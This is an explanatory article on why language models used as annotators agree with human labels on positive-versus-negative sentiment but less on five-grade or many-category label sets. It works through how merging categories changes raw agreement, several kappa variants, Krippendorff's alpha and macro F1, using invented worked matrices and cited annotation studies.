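# Why language models that agree with humans on positive versus negative disagree on finer labels

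## Models as annotators and the fineness of a label set

Annotation means attaching labels to items, usually texts or images, so that people can count them, sort them or train software on them. An annotator reads a comment, looks at a photograph or compares a web page with a search query, then picks a label from someone else's list. Until a few years ago, nearly all annotators were people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work. They often match human annotators when the choice is between positive and negative, but match them less well when the same material calls for five grades or twenty categories.

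Annotators normally work from a codebook, a document that defines each label and explains how to label awkward cases, which account for most of the difficulty in annotation. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had people sort tweets by whether they were about content moderation, the screening of posts by social media sites. Under their codebook, a tweet was relevant if it discussed moderation. A Donald Trump tweet that Twitter had marked "disputed" was irrelevant because it had been moderated but did not discuss moderation.

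*AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, notes that bad labels lead to bad findings because researchers use labels to train and evaluate models, and draw conclusions from both. Trained research assistants and subject experts are expensive. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire by the task on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, are cheaper but less dependable. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, add that human annotators get tired, lose attention and change how they interpret the categories as they work.

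A model can label a text when given only a definition, the text and a request for a label. Pangakis and his co-authors used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label just over 200,000 text samples for about $420. Prices like that change which projects are worth attempting. *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists by Dell and Rambachan (2026), lists open-ended survey answers, historical documents and satellite images among the materials that researchers can now turn into data at very low cost per item.

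The things that models label vary a good deal:

- Sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text or picture is.
- Emotion, which splits sentiment into kinds such as anger, grief or relief.
- Search relevance. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how Microsoft uses labels saying whether a page helps a given searcher to evaluate and tune its search engine.
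- Toxicity and its relatives. Among the datasets that Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, put together, toxicity is a yes-or-no label, while offensiveness and politeness run from 1 to 5.
- The quality of other models' answers, a use that goes by the name "LLM-as-a-judge".

Each of these labels gets its meaning from its definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game but not under a hate speech rule, because it targets no protected group.

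### Label sets, resolution and merging

A label set is the list of labels an annotator must choose from. Its resolution is how finely it divides what is being judged, so five grades of sentiment have higher resolution than two. Polarity is the coarsest division of sentiment, usually into positive and negative, sometimes with neutral added.

Some label sets are ordered, so errors can be larger or smaller. PerceptSent, a collection of 5,000 photographs of urban scenes, uses five grades: negative, slightly negative, neutral, slightly positive and positive. Calling a negative scene slightly negative is off by one step, and calling it positive is off by four.

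Other label sets are categories with no order. Gilardi and his co-authors sorted tweets into six topics, including Section 230 (a US law central to content moderation), the Trump ban and complaints. If a tweet is put in the wrong topic, the error can't be measured in steps, although some pairs of topics may be easier to mix up than others.

A hierarchy nests fine labels inside broad ones. The best-known example in this literature is *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people labeled with 27 emotions or neutral. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses these labels as 28 categories, as seven (six broad emotion families plus neutral), and as four (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). In the four-way version, *ISBC* (2026) counts gratitude and relief as positive, annoyance and grief as negative,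 and surprise and confusion as ambiguous. Codebooks for social research are often hierarchical too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) uses one with 20 labels under 7 themes for conversations about health and vaccines.

Finer label sets usually have some categories with few examples. Of the 36,308 GoEmotions training comments with exactly one label, 12,823 are labeled neutral and 39 are labeled grief. Demszky and colleagues tried to keep the emotions from overlapping because near-synonyms make annotation harder, but some overlap is hard to avoid with 27 emotions.

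Merging means combining fine labels into coarser ones after annotators have assigned them. Offering annotators only the coarse labels is a different procedure and may produce different answers. Researchers often merge labels for practical reasons. Thomas and colleagues, for example, had some search topics with two grades of relevance and others with three, so they combined "relevant" and "highly relevant" to make the topics comparable.

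Merging an ordered scale into two labels requires choosing where to split it, and that choice affects which disagreements count as errors. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, graded relevance from 0 to 3 in both 2021 and 2022. For whole documents, *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) counts grades 1, 2 and 3 as relevant. For short passages, *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) counts only grades 2 and 3. The difference is reasonable because a grade 1 document gives at least a little useful information, whereas a grade 1 passage seems related to the query but does not answer it. If the reference label is 1 and an annotator gives a 0, the merged labels disagree only under the 2021 rule. If the annotator gives a 2 instead, they disagree only under the 2022 rule.

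Unordered label sets have a similar problem. Surprise may be pleasant or unpleasant, so GoEmotions puts it in an "ambiguous" group. A researcher who wants only positive and negative labels must either discard the comments in that group or force each one into a positive or negative label.

### Counting agreements and errors

To compare two annotators, researchers usually start with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each human label occurred with each model label. Here is an invented one for 100 comments and two categories.

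| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human: toxic | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Human: not toxic | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The agreements lie on the diagonal, 16 + 72 = 88, so raw agreement is 88%. That figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, since a program that always answered "not toxic" would reach 80%. Precision and recall measure performance on one category at a time. Precision is the share of the model's "toxic" labels that the human also gave, 16 out of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the human's "toxic" labels that the model also gave, 16 out of 20, or 0.80. The program that always answers "not toxic" has a recall of zero despite its 80% raw agreement. A common summary, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here about 0.73.

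With five grades, the table grows to 25 cells, 20 of which are disagreements. With the 28 GoEmotions categories, it has 784 cells, 756 of which are disagreements. Merging neighbouring labels adds their rows and columns together, so some cells that counted as disagreements become part of the diagonal.

All of this treats the human label as correct by convention. Thomas and colleagues point out that if a model and a human agree on 80% of items, the other 20% may be the model's errors, the human's, or a mix. A confusion matrix can't distinguish these cases.

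### Early enthusiasm and later checks

Much of the early excitement about model annotators goes back to a spring 2023 study by Gilardi and his co-authors. They found that gpt-3.5-turbo, then available through the ChatGPT API, was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than Mechanical Turk workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. They measured accuracy against the labels of trained research assistants, on label sets of two to fourteen classes, and only on texts where two assistants agreed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

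The restriction to agreed texts matters for fine labels because it removes the items on which people differ, though I would not conclude too much from it on its own.

Later results have been more mixed. Pangakis and colleagues recast 27 tasks from recent social science articles as yes-or-no questions and got a median F1 of 0.707 from GPT-4. Precision or recall fell below 0.5 on nine of the tasks, so having only two options does not guarantee good labels. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human judgements on 20 datasets, some categorical and some graded, and found that agreement varied widely between tasks. The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the spread between tasks is more informative than the scores.

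A model's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. On graded judgements, Bavaresco and colleagues found that models correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the reverse on 1,600 news summaries rated from 1 to 5 by three experts and five crowd workers. One model's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. For labels of evaluative language, *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) concludes that agreement was too low to rely on either the human or the machine annotations as training data.

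Researchers do not yet fully heed these warnings. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on model annotation in the social sciences. Of these, 85 recommended it at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not discuss validating the model, even though labelling errors can affect a study's conclusions.

### Three explanations for one mismatch

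Suppose five people rate a photograph of a run-down street. Three call it slightly negative and two call it negative, so the majority label is slightly negative. If a model calls it negative, that is an error on the five-grade scale but counts as agreement once the two negative grades are merged. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026), which tested a model on PerceptSent photographs, treats such near misses as a failure of granularity rather than a failure to understand the scene. That may be right, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

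One reason models agree with humans more on coarse labels is arithmetic. When fine labels are merged, annotations that matched still match and some that differed may now match too, so raw agreement can only rise or stay the same. Guessing also gets easier. An annotator who picks at random, with equal chances, matches the reference label half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. Any pair of imperfect annotators, including two humans, would show some of this pattern, so it is not specific to language models.

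Another reason is that people disagree with one another about fine labels. Two of the five people in the example gave the same answer as the model, so they were also wrong by the majority label. If the line between negative and slightly negative is a matter of taste, no annotator can match everyone, and it is fairer to compare the model's score with the human baseline than with a perfect score. The human baseline is how much people agree with one another on the same items, using the same label set. If it falls as far as the model's score when the labels get finer, there is no extra problem with the model to explain.

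The remaining possibility is that the model doesn't make the distinction as humans do. It might set the threshold between one grade and the next lower or higher than people do, or avoid the middle of the scale. Casanova and colleagues worry that, with unordered categories, it might apply a meaning of "annoyance" or "toxic" that it learned in training instead of the one in the codebook. These errors should lean in a consistent direction, and the model should fall further behind the human baseline as the labels get finer.

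These explanations are compatible, and I expect most real datasets to contain some of each. The photograph alone can't distinguish them, because all three would produce the same mismatch. Telling them apart requires many items, each labeled by several people, and scores for both people and the model on the same label set at more than one level of detail.

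## What merging categories does to agreement scores

Merging categories can't lower raw agreement, but it can raise or lower Cohen's kappa, and its effect on weighted kappas depends on which categories stay separate. Calculating all these scores on the same set of labels shows how much of a model's better performance on coarse labels comes from the choice of score.

The matrix below is invented. It covers 100 texts, 20 at each of five human grades.

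| Human grade | Model: negative | Model: slightly negative | Model: neutral | Model: slightly positive | Model: positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly negative | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Slightly positive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

This model never confuses a positive text with a negative one, but it misjudges intensity. It moves most of the slightly positive and slightly negative texts to the ends of the scale, and it spreads the neutral texts across almost all the grades. The human used each grade 20 times, while the model used the five grades 37, 9, 9, 8 and 37 times. The scores for this matrix and for the normal-distribution case below were calculated directly from the formulas, not taken from published results.

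### The formulas

Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of items to which the human gave label $i$ and the model gave label $j$. Let $p_{i+}$ be the share of all items that the human put in $i$, and $p_{+j}$ the share that the model put in $j$. Raw agreement adds up the diagonal:

$$p_o = \sum_i p_{ii}$$

Here that is 0.53.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_i p_{i+}\,p_{+i}$$

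Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, explain this kind of chance agreement with loaded dice. Each annotator rolls a die that lands on each label as often as that annotator used it, and $p_e$ is the probability that the two dice match. In the worked matrix, $p_e$ is 0.20, so kappa is 0.33 / 0.80, or 0.41.

Weighted kappa counts disagreements by size. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, write it as one minus a ratio of observed to chance disagreement:

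$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{i+}\,p_{+j}}$$

The penalty $w_{ij}$ is $|i-j|$ for linear weights and $(i-j)^2$ for quadratic weights. If every disagreement gets a penalty of 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa. The human and the model are 0.57 grades apart on average, compared with 1.83 expected by chance, so linear kappa is 0.69. The mean squared gap is 0.77, compared with 5.13 expected by chance, so quadratic kappa is 0.85. With only two labels, every disagreement is one grade apart, so all three kappas are equal.

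Krippendorff's alpha has the same shape, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, but handles missing labels and any number of annotators. Suppose item $u$ has $m_u$ labels, and items with at least two labels contribute $n$ labels in total. Then

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{a \neq b}\delta(x_{ua}, x_{ub}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{s \neq t}\delta(x_s, x_t)$$

The first sum compares labels on the same item, and the second compares every label in the pool with every other, regardless of item. The distance $\delta$ depends on the scale. For unordered categories it is 0 or 1, and for grades treated as evenly spaced numbers it is the squared difference. Alpha on the worked matrix is 0.40 with the first distance and 0.85 with the second, so an alpha reported without its distance is hard to interpret.

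Macro F1 takes the F1 of each category and averages over the $K$ categories:

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{2\,p_{ii}}{p_{i+} + p_{+i}}$$

The two end grades score 0.67 each and the three in the middle about 0.35, for an average of 0.48.

Agreement scores for the same 100 pairs of labels range from 0.40 to 0.85 before any categories are merged. Scores on real data also vary this way. In an example from De Raadt and colleagues, two observers rated one teacher on 35 items using four grades. Kappa was 0.61, linear kappa 0.68, quadratic kappa 0.77 and the Pearson correlation 0.83.

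### Why raw agreement cannot fall and kappa can

Merging labels $i$ and $j$ adds $p_{ij} + p_{ji}$ to raw agreement, so it can't fall. In the worked matrix, merging the two negative grades into one label and the two positive grades into another turns 28 near misses into agreements, which raises raw agreement from 0.53 to 0.81. Merging neutral into positive as well adds nine more, which raises it to 0.90.

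This guarantee applies only to merging. A researcher who wants only positive and negative labels may instead discard every text that either annotator called neutral. That leaves 76 texts in the worked matrix, and the model agrees with the human on all of them. Raw agreement and kappa are both 1.00 because discarding those texts removes the model's worst category from the sample.

Kappa has no such guarantee because merging also raises chance agreement, by $p_{i+}p_{+j} + p_{j+}p_{+i}$. Kappa can rise or fall, depending on how much raw agreement and chance agreement each rise. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, illustrates this with a table from Cohen's original 1960 paper, in which the mother and father in 200 couples each chose one of three personality types for their oldest child. Kappa is 0.492. Merging types 1 and 3 raises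 it to 0.524, and merging types 2 and 3 raises it to 0.560. Merging types 1 and 2 lowers it to 0.308, even though raw agreement rises from 0.70 to 0.82. Types 1 and 2 were the most common, so the merged category holds 80% of the fathers' answers and 90% of the mothers', and chance agreement rises from 0.41 to 0.74.

The exact condition, which Warrens adapts from earlier work by Schouten, is that merging $i$ and $j$ raises kappa if and only if

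$$\frac{p_{ij} + p_{ji}}{p_{i+}p_{+j} + p_{j+}p_{+i}} > \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

The left side is how often annotators confuse this pair of labels, relative to chance. The right side is the same ratio for all disagreements, which equals $1 - \kappa$. So merging two labels raises kappa when annotators confuse them more, relative to chance, than they confuse labels overall. Warrens proves that every nontrivial table with at least three categories has at least one pair that raises kappa when merged and at least one that lowers it.

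Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average*, treats merging as partitioning the categories. There are ten ways to merge two of the five grades in the worked matrix. Disagreement between any two grades, whether observed or expected by chance, disappears in the one table that merges them and remains in the other nine. The original kappa of 0.41 is therefore a weighted average of the ten merged kappas, so unless all ten are equal, some must be above 0.41 and some below.

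In this matrix, all four mergers of neighbouring grades raise kappa, and all six mergers of non-neighbouring grades lower it. Merging the two negative grades gives a kappa of 0.53, while merging negative with positive gives 0.28. Merging neighbours can also lower kappa if some grades have already been merged. With three classes (negative; slightly negative or neutral; and either positive grade), raw agreement is 0.72 and kappa is 0.58. Merging the last two, so that the only distinction left is whether a text is fully negative, raises raw agreement to 0.81 but lowers kappa to 0.55.

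Repeated mergers can greatly raise or lower kappa. Warrens takes a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, with five categories and a kappa of 0.182. Successively merging categories 2 to 5 raises kappa to 0.406, while another sequence of mergers lowers it to −0.282. A researcher who tries several groupings and reports the best one will nearly always find an improvement. Warrens warns against choosing categories on statistical grounds alone, since the merged scale may be more reliable but make less sense.

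Macro F1 can fall as well. Suppose a model labels two categories perfectly and mixes up two others, with F1 scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Merging the two perfect categories leaves scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67, even though none of the model's labels have become less accurate.

For the mergers that most researchers would choose, the worked matrix gives these scores:

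| Score | Five grades | Negative, neutral, positive | Negative or not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Linear kappa | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The model's kappa is twice as high for the two polarity labels as for the five grades, but its quadratic kappa is slightly higher for the five grades.

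### Linear kappa and the four cuts

A five-grade scale has four cuts, and two labels three grades apart fall on opposite sides of three of them. The distance between two grades is the number of cuts between them. This makes linear kappa much easier to interpret than its formula suggests.

Splitting the worked matrix at each cut in turn gives four small tables, each with two labels:

| Cut | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance disagreement |
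| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative against the rest | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Both negative grades against the rest | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Both positive grades against the rest | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Positive against the rest | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The disagreements at the four cuts (0.19, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.19) add up to 0.57, the average distance between the human and the model. The chance disagreements add up to 1.83, the average distance by chance. Linear kappa is one minus the ratio of these two sums, so it is an average of the four kappas, weighted by the last column.

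Vanbelle and Albert published this result in 2009 in *A note on the linearly weighted kappa coefficient for ordinal scales*, partly to answer the complaint that the weights in weighted kappa are arbitrary. Using linear weights is equivalent to splitting a graded scale into a series of yes-or-no questions and combining the scores on all of them, so linear weights at least have a definite meaning. Warrens stated the result in the title of a follow-up paper, *Cohen's Linearly Weighted Kappa is a Weighted Average of 2×2 Kappas*.

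In the worked matrix, merging five grades into three classes removes the first and last cuts, which separate strong feelings from slight ones, and keeps the middle two. The model did badly on the two cuts that were removed. Linear kappa therefore rises from 0.69 to 0.81, the average for the two remaining cuts, even though the model is no better at those cuts than before.

For this reason the four separate kappas are more useful than their average. Here the linear kappa of 0.69 comes from good middle cuts and poor outer ones, but four cuts at 0.69 each would give the same figure. That pattern would suggest general noise, which would have a different remedy. As with the two TREC rules for relevance, agreement depends on the cut. The same model has a kappa of 0.80 on whether a text is negative at all and 0.55 on whether it is fully negative.

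### Quadratic kappa and the intraclass correlation

Quadratic weights make an error of two grades count four times as much as an error of one. Since most disagreements between competent annotators are adjacent errors, the score is usually high. It also belongs to a different family. De Raadt and colleagues give it in terms of the two annotators' means $m$, variances $s^2$ and covariance $s_{12}$ over $n$ items:

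$$\kappa_q = \frac{2 s_{12}}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \frac{n}{n-1}(m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

Apart from a small-sample correction, this score is the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation (ICC). Vanbelle and colleagues consider the two interchangeable once there are about 20 items. They interpret the score as the share of total variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between items, rather than from differences between annotators or other error. On that interpretation, 85% of the variation in the worked matrix comes from real differences between the texts.

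If one annotator's average rating is higher, the last term in the formula grows and quadratic kappa drops. It also drops, though less, if one annotator spreads ratings more widely, because the variances no longer match. In the worked matrix the means are almost equal, at 3.00 and 2.99, but the model's variance is 3.13 against the human's 2.00 because the model uses the ends of the scale so much. The Pearson correlation, which is unaffected by either kind of mismatch, is 0.87. The model's overuse of the end grades therefore lowers quadratic kappa by only about 0.02, although it greatly reduces exact agreement.

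Suppose, as an extreme case, that a human uses grades 1 to 4 equally often and a model always answers exactly one grade higher, so they never agree. Cohen's kappa is −0.23, linear kappa 0.33 and quadratic kappa 0.71. The quadratic score is too low for a researcher who wants to rank texts, since the order is perfect, and far too high for one who wants to count how many texts are "slightly negative".

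Warrens showed in 2012 that, with an odd number of grades, quadratic kappa can also be unaffected by exact agreement on the middle grade. This happens when one annotator uses grades 1 and 5 equally often, and likewise 2 and 4, as the human in the worked matrix does. Removing the five texts that both annotators called neutral, so that the model never matches a human neutral, leaves quadratic kappa at 0.85 but lowers ordinary kappa from 0.41 to 0.38. Adding a thousand agreed neutrals wouldn't change quadratic kappa either. This matters because neutral is often the hardest grade in sentiment work.

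Partly because of such cases, *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* repeats Warrens's recommendation to use linear rather than quadratic weights when a study reports a single score for graded labels. It also cautions against using the same verbal benchmarks, such as "moderate" or "substantial", for every weighting scheme. This caution seems right, because switching from no weights to quadratic weights on the worked matrix would raise the model's agreement by two such grades without changing a label.

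### Skewed label frequencies

Merging changes how evenly the labels are spread, and chance-corrected scores are sensitive to that even when an annotator's error rates stay the same. Take a model that catches 80% of toxic comments and correctly passes 90% of the others, which are the rates in the toxicity table of the previous section. Changing only the share of toxic comments gives:

| Toxic comments | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
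| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

When only 2% of comments are toxic, two annotators who mostly answer "not toxic" will agree 87% of the time by chance. That leaves at most 13 percentage points of agreement above chance, and a modest number of false alarms eliminates most of that. Raw agreement still rises slightly because the model is better at labeling non-toxic comments, which now make up most of the data.

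Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this is a fault. Moons and Vandervieren (2023) summarise the two positions in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*. Gwet objects that the chance term treats every label as though it were assigned at random, when annotators mostly know what they are doing. Kraemer and colleagues reply that any measure has trouble showing high reliability when the items are nearly all alike. Vanbelle and colleagues similarly treat reliability as the ability to tell items apart. By that standard, the low score in the last row of the table is correct. For a researcher who wants the model to find the 2% of comments that are toxic, 0.21 is more informative than 0.90, because about six out of seven of the model's "toxic" labels are wrong.

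*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in real labels. Three language models used a five-point agreement scale to rate whether surgical studies should report each of 166 items. The researchers merged the ratings into three classes (1–2, 3 and 4–5) and compared them with three levels of consensus in a panel of surgeons.

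| Model | Answers of 4 or 5 | Raw agreement | Linear kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.3% | 0.506 | 0.191 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.3% | 0.512 | 0.152 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 0.518 | 0.076 |

İyigün and colleagues attribute the spread in kappa to the skewed answers rather than to differences between the models. They note that Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to skew, is about 0.35 for all three. They are right that these kappas can't rank the models. If the answers are instead merged as 1–3, 4 and 5, all three kappas rise and Gemini scores higher than Claude, 0.496 to 0.450.

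Still, the low kappas are informative. The panel reached strong agreement on 82 of the 166 items, so a program that answered "strongly agree" every time would have a raw agreement of 0.49 and a kappa of zero. GPT-5.2 came close to doing that, and its kappa was close to zero. Much of the problem comes from the merger, which removed the difference between a 4 and a 5. Because the models' answers were so positive, that difference was most of the information they contained.

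Mismatched label frequencies also limit kappa. Rapallo (2020) notes in *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* that kappa can reach 1 only if both annotators give each label to the same number of texts. In the worked matrix, the model could match the human on at most 66 of the 100 texts without changing how often it uses each grade, which caps its five-grade kappa at 0.57. The cap is 0.82 with three classes and 0.88 with two classes split between slightly negative and neutral. So part of the low five-grade score comes from how often the model uses each grade, rather than which texts it gives that grade.

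Skew also affects agreement scores for fine unordered labels, because ordinary kappa is an average of the kappas for each category against all the rest, weighted so that rare categories count for little. In the single-label GoEmotions training comments, grief would have roughly a thousandth of the weight in kappa but 1/28 of the weight in macro F1. A model that is very poor at labeling rare emotions can therefore have a decent kappa but a low macro F1. Merging the rare emotions into broad families then raises macro F1 sharply and kappa much less.

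### A fall with no special failure

The model in the worked example was built to be weak on fine labels. It is more useful to compare it with annotators who don't have this weakness and see how far their scores would fall.

Suppose each text has a position on a continuous scale of sentiment, and two annotators each perceive that position with some error. Their perceptions follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.8. Both annotators turn perceptions into labels by cutting the scale at the same thresholds, which produce groups of equal size. Only the number of cuts changes between label sets, and the annotators perceive the texts equally well in each.

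| Score | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Linear kappa | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Kappa falls by almost half when the labels are finer. It corrects for chance agreement, but chance is only part of the problem. With more categories, the thresholds between them lie closer together, so an error in perception that would have left a text in the same category can now move it into another. Kappa counts each such move as a full disagreement, however small the error.

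Quadratic kappa rises towards the underlying correlation of 0.8 as the grades get finer. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, found that this rise can be expected under a broad range of conditions, and that linear kappa is less sensitive to the number of categories. Linear kappa hardly changes here because the cuts are about equally hard to agree on. With five groups, the kappas at the four cuts are 0.56, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.56.

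Agreement is also lower in the middle grades, without any special cause. With five groups, the second annotator matches the first on 65% of texts in each end group, 36% in the second and fourth groups and 32% in the middle one. Each end group borders only one other group and includes extreme texts that nobody would misplace. So when a study reports that a model is good at "very positive" and "very negative" and bad at everything in between, that pattern alone isn't evidence of anything unusual about the model.

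This gives a rough way to divide up the fall in kappa in the worked matrix. At the cut between slightly negative and neutral, the model's kappa is 0.80. Two annotators of the kind just described would need a correlation of about 0.95 to reach that. With the same correlation and five equal groups, their kappa would be about 0.6, while the model's is 0.41. So about half of the drop from 0.80 to 0.41 would occur for any annotator who agreed equally well on polarity, and the other half is specific to the model. That second half arises at the two outer cuts, where a correlation of 0.95 predicts a kappa of 0.78 and the model's kappa is 0.55.

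The split depends on the assumptions, and real sentiment may not be normally distributed. If most texts are clearly positive or clearly negative, with few near the border, polarity will be easy to label and the grades within each pole comparatively hard, for people as well as models. The normal curve would then predict too small a fall in agreement, and some of the apparent defect in the model would come from the texts. Only a human baseline on the same items can settle that. The calculation also doesn't apply to unordered categories, which have no single scale to cut.

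### Comparing scores across resolutions

Most comparisons between coarse and fine labels use scores that can't support them. Raw agreement, macro F1, ordinary kappa and unordered alpha all fall steeply as labels get finer in the fixed-correlation case, even though the annotators' perception never changes. A model with a kappa of 0.59 on two labels and 0.33 on five may therefore have no particular difficulty with fine labels. Quadratic kappa, by contrast, tends to rise with the number of grades, so a five-grade score that equals the two-label score can hide a real deterioration, as it nearly does in the worked matrix. Alpha with squared distances has the same problem, as does comparing an ICC on grades with a kappa on two labels.

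Linear kappa is the most reliable single score for comparing agreement on ordered labels across different numbers of categories. It stays nearly constant when an annotator is equally good at every cut between adjacent labels, so a clear change suggests that the added or deleted cuts differ in difficulty from the others. Skewed label frequencies can still affect it, and it is meaningless for unordered categories.

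Comparing kappa at a fixed cut is safer still. If one study asks for five grades and another asks only "negative or not", merging the first study's grades into "negative or not" makes the two kappas comparable. If the texts are the same, the difference between the kappas shows how the change of scale affected the answers. A researcher can also estimate the correlation underlying the grades directly with the polychoric correlation, which doesn't depend on the number of grades as long as the normal model fits.

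Agreement scores are easier to compare when they use the same number of grades. If a model and a second human label the same texts with the same five grades, and each is scored against the same first human, the number of grades affects both scores alike. Kappa is then a fair choice, as is quadratic kappa for someone who cares mainly about large errors. The size of the gap between the two scores still can't be compared directly with the gap at two grades, because merging grades can compress or stretch the scores, depending on the formula. But the comparison still shows which annotator agrees more with the first human, and if the model trails the second human only at five grades, merging doesn't explain it.

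Vanbelle and colleagues recommend that studies report one score in plain units, such as raw agreement or the average distance in grades, along with one chance-corrected score and the distribution of the labels. For questions about resolution, the full confusion matrix is better. It has 25 cells for a five-grade scale, and readers can use it to recompute every two-annotator score here at any cut, including scores the original study didn't report.

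## Studies that score the same labels at several levels of detail

The simplest way to see how agreement changes with the level of detail is to have a model label everything once on the finest scale, merge its labels into coarser ones, and score each version against human labels merged in the same way. Because the model's answers stay fixed, any gap between the coarse and fine scores must come from how the score is calculated and which labels the model and the humans mixed up, not from a change of prompt.

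The drawback of merging fine labels is that a model offered only the coarse ones might have answered differently. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that, in judging search relevance, models overrated passages less often when the researchers merged graded labels than when they asked for a yes or no.

Researchers can also choose whether to merge human votes before or after counting them. Suppose two people call a photograph negative, two call it slightly negative and one calls it neutral. No grade has three of the five votes, so the photograph has no majority label on the five-grade scale. If the researcher merges the votes before counting them, the photograph has four votes for negative. A study that merges votes first and keeps only items with a majority will therefore score more items on coarse labels than on fine ones.

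### Fifty urban photographs

Da Silva and colleagues found one of the steepest falls in agreement. They had Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model that can read images, grade 50 of the 5,000 PerceptSent photographs, with 8 to 12 in each of the five grades. Five people had already graded each photograph.

The researchers were mainly interested in personas, short descriptions in the prompt of the person whose view the model should take. They combined two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personalities (analytical, empathetic and pragmatic) into 24 personas and ran 50 agents, or separate copies of the model, for each. The 1,200 agents produced 59,708 usable labels. The researchers also ran the model five times with no persona and took its most common answer for each photograph.

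The prompt always offered all five grades. The table gives scores against the human majority, counting only photographs on which at least three of the five people agreed.

| Version | Photographs | Macro F1, personas | Macro F1, no persona | Kappa, personas | Kappa, no persona | Type of kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes, negative polarity | 50 | 0.807 | 0.862 | 0.615 | 0.725 | Ordinary |
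| Two classes, positive polarity | 50 | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.597 | 0.672 | Ordinary |
| Three classes | 45 | 0.588 | 0.665 | 0.448 | 0.507 | Linear |
| Five grades | 36 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.791 | 0.879 | Quadratic |

With personas, macro F1 falls from about 0.80 on two classes to 0.309 on five. Much of this drop occurs because the model gave one of the two end grades 77.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the human annotators. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the model recognises polarity but collapses the grades in between.

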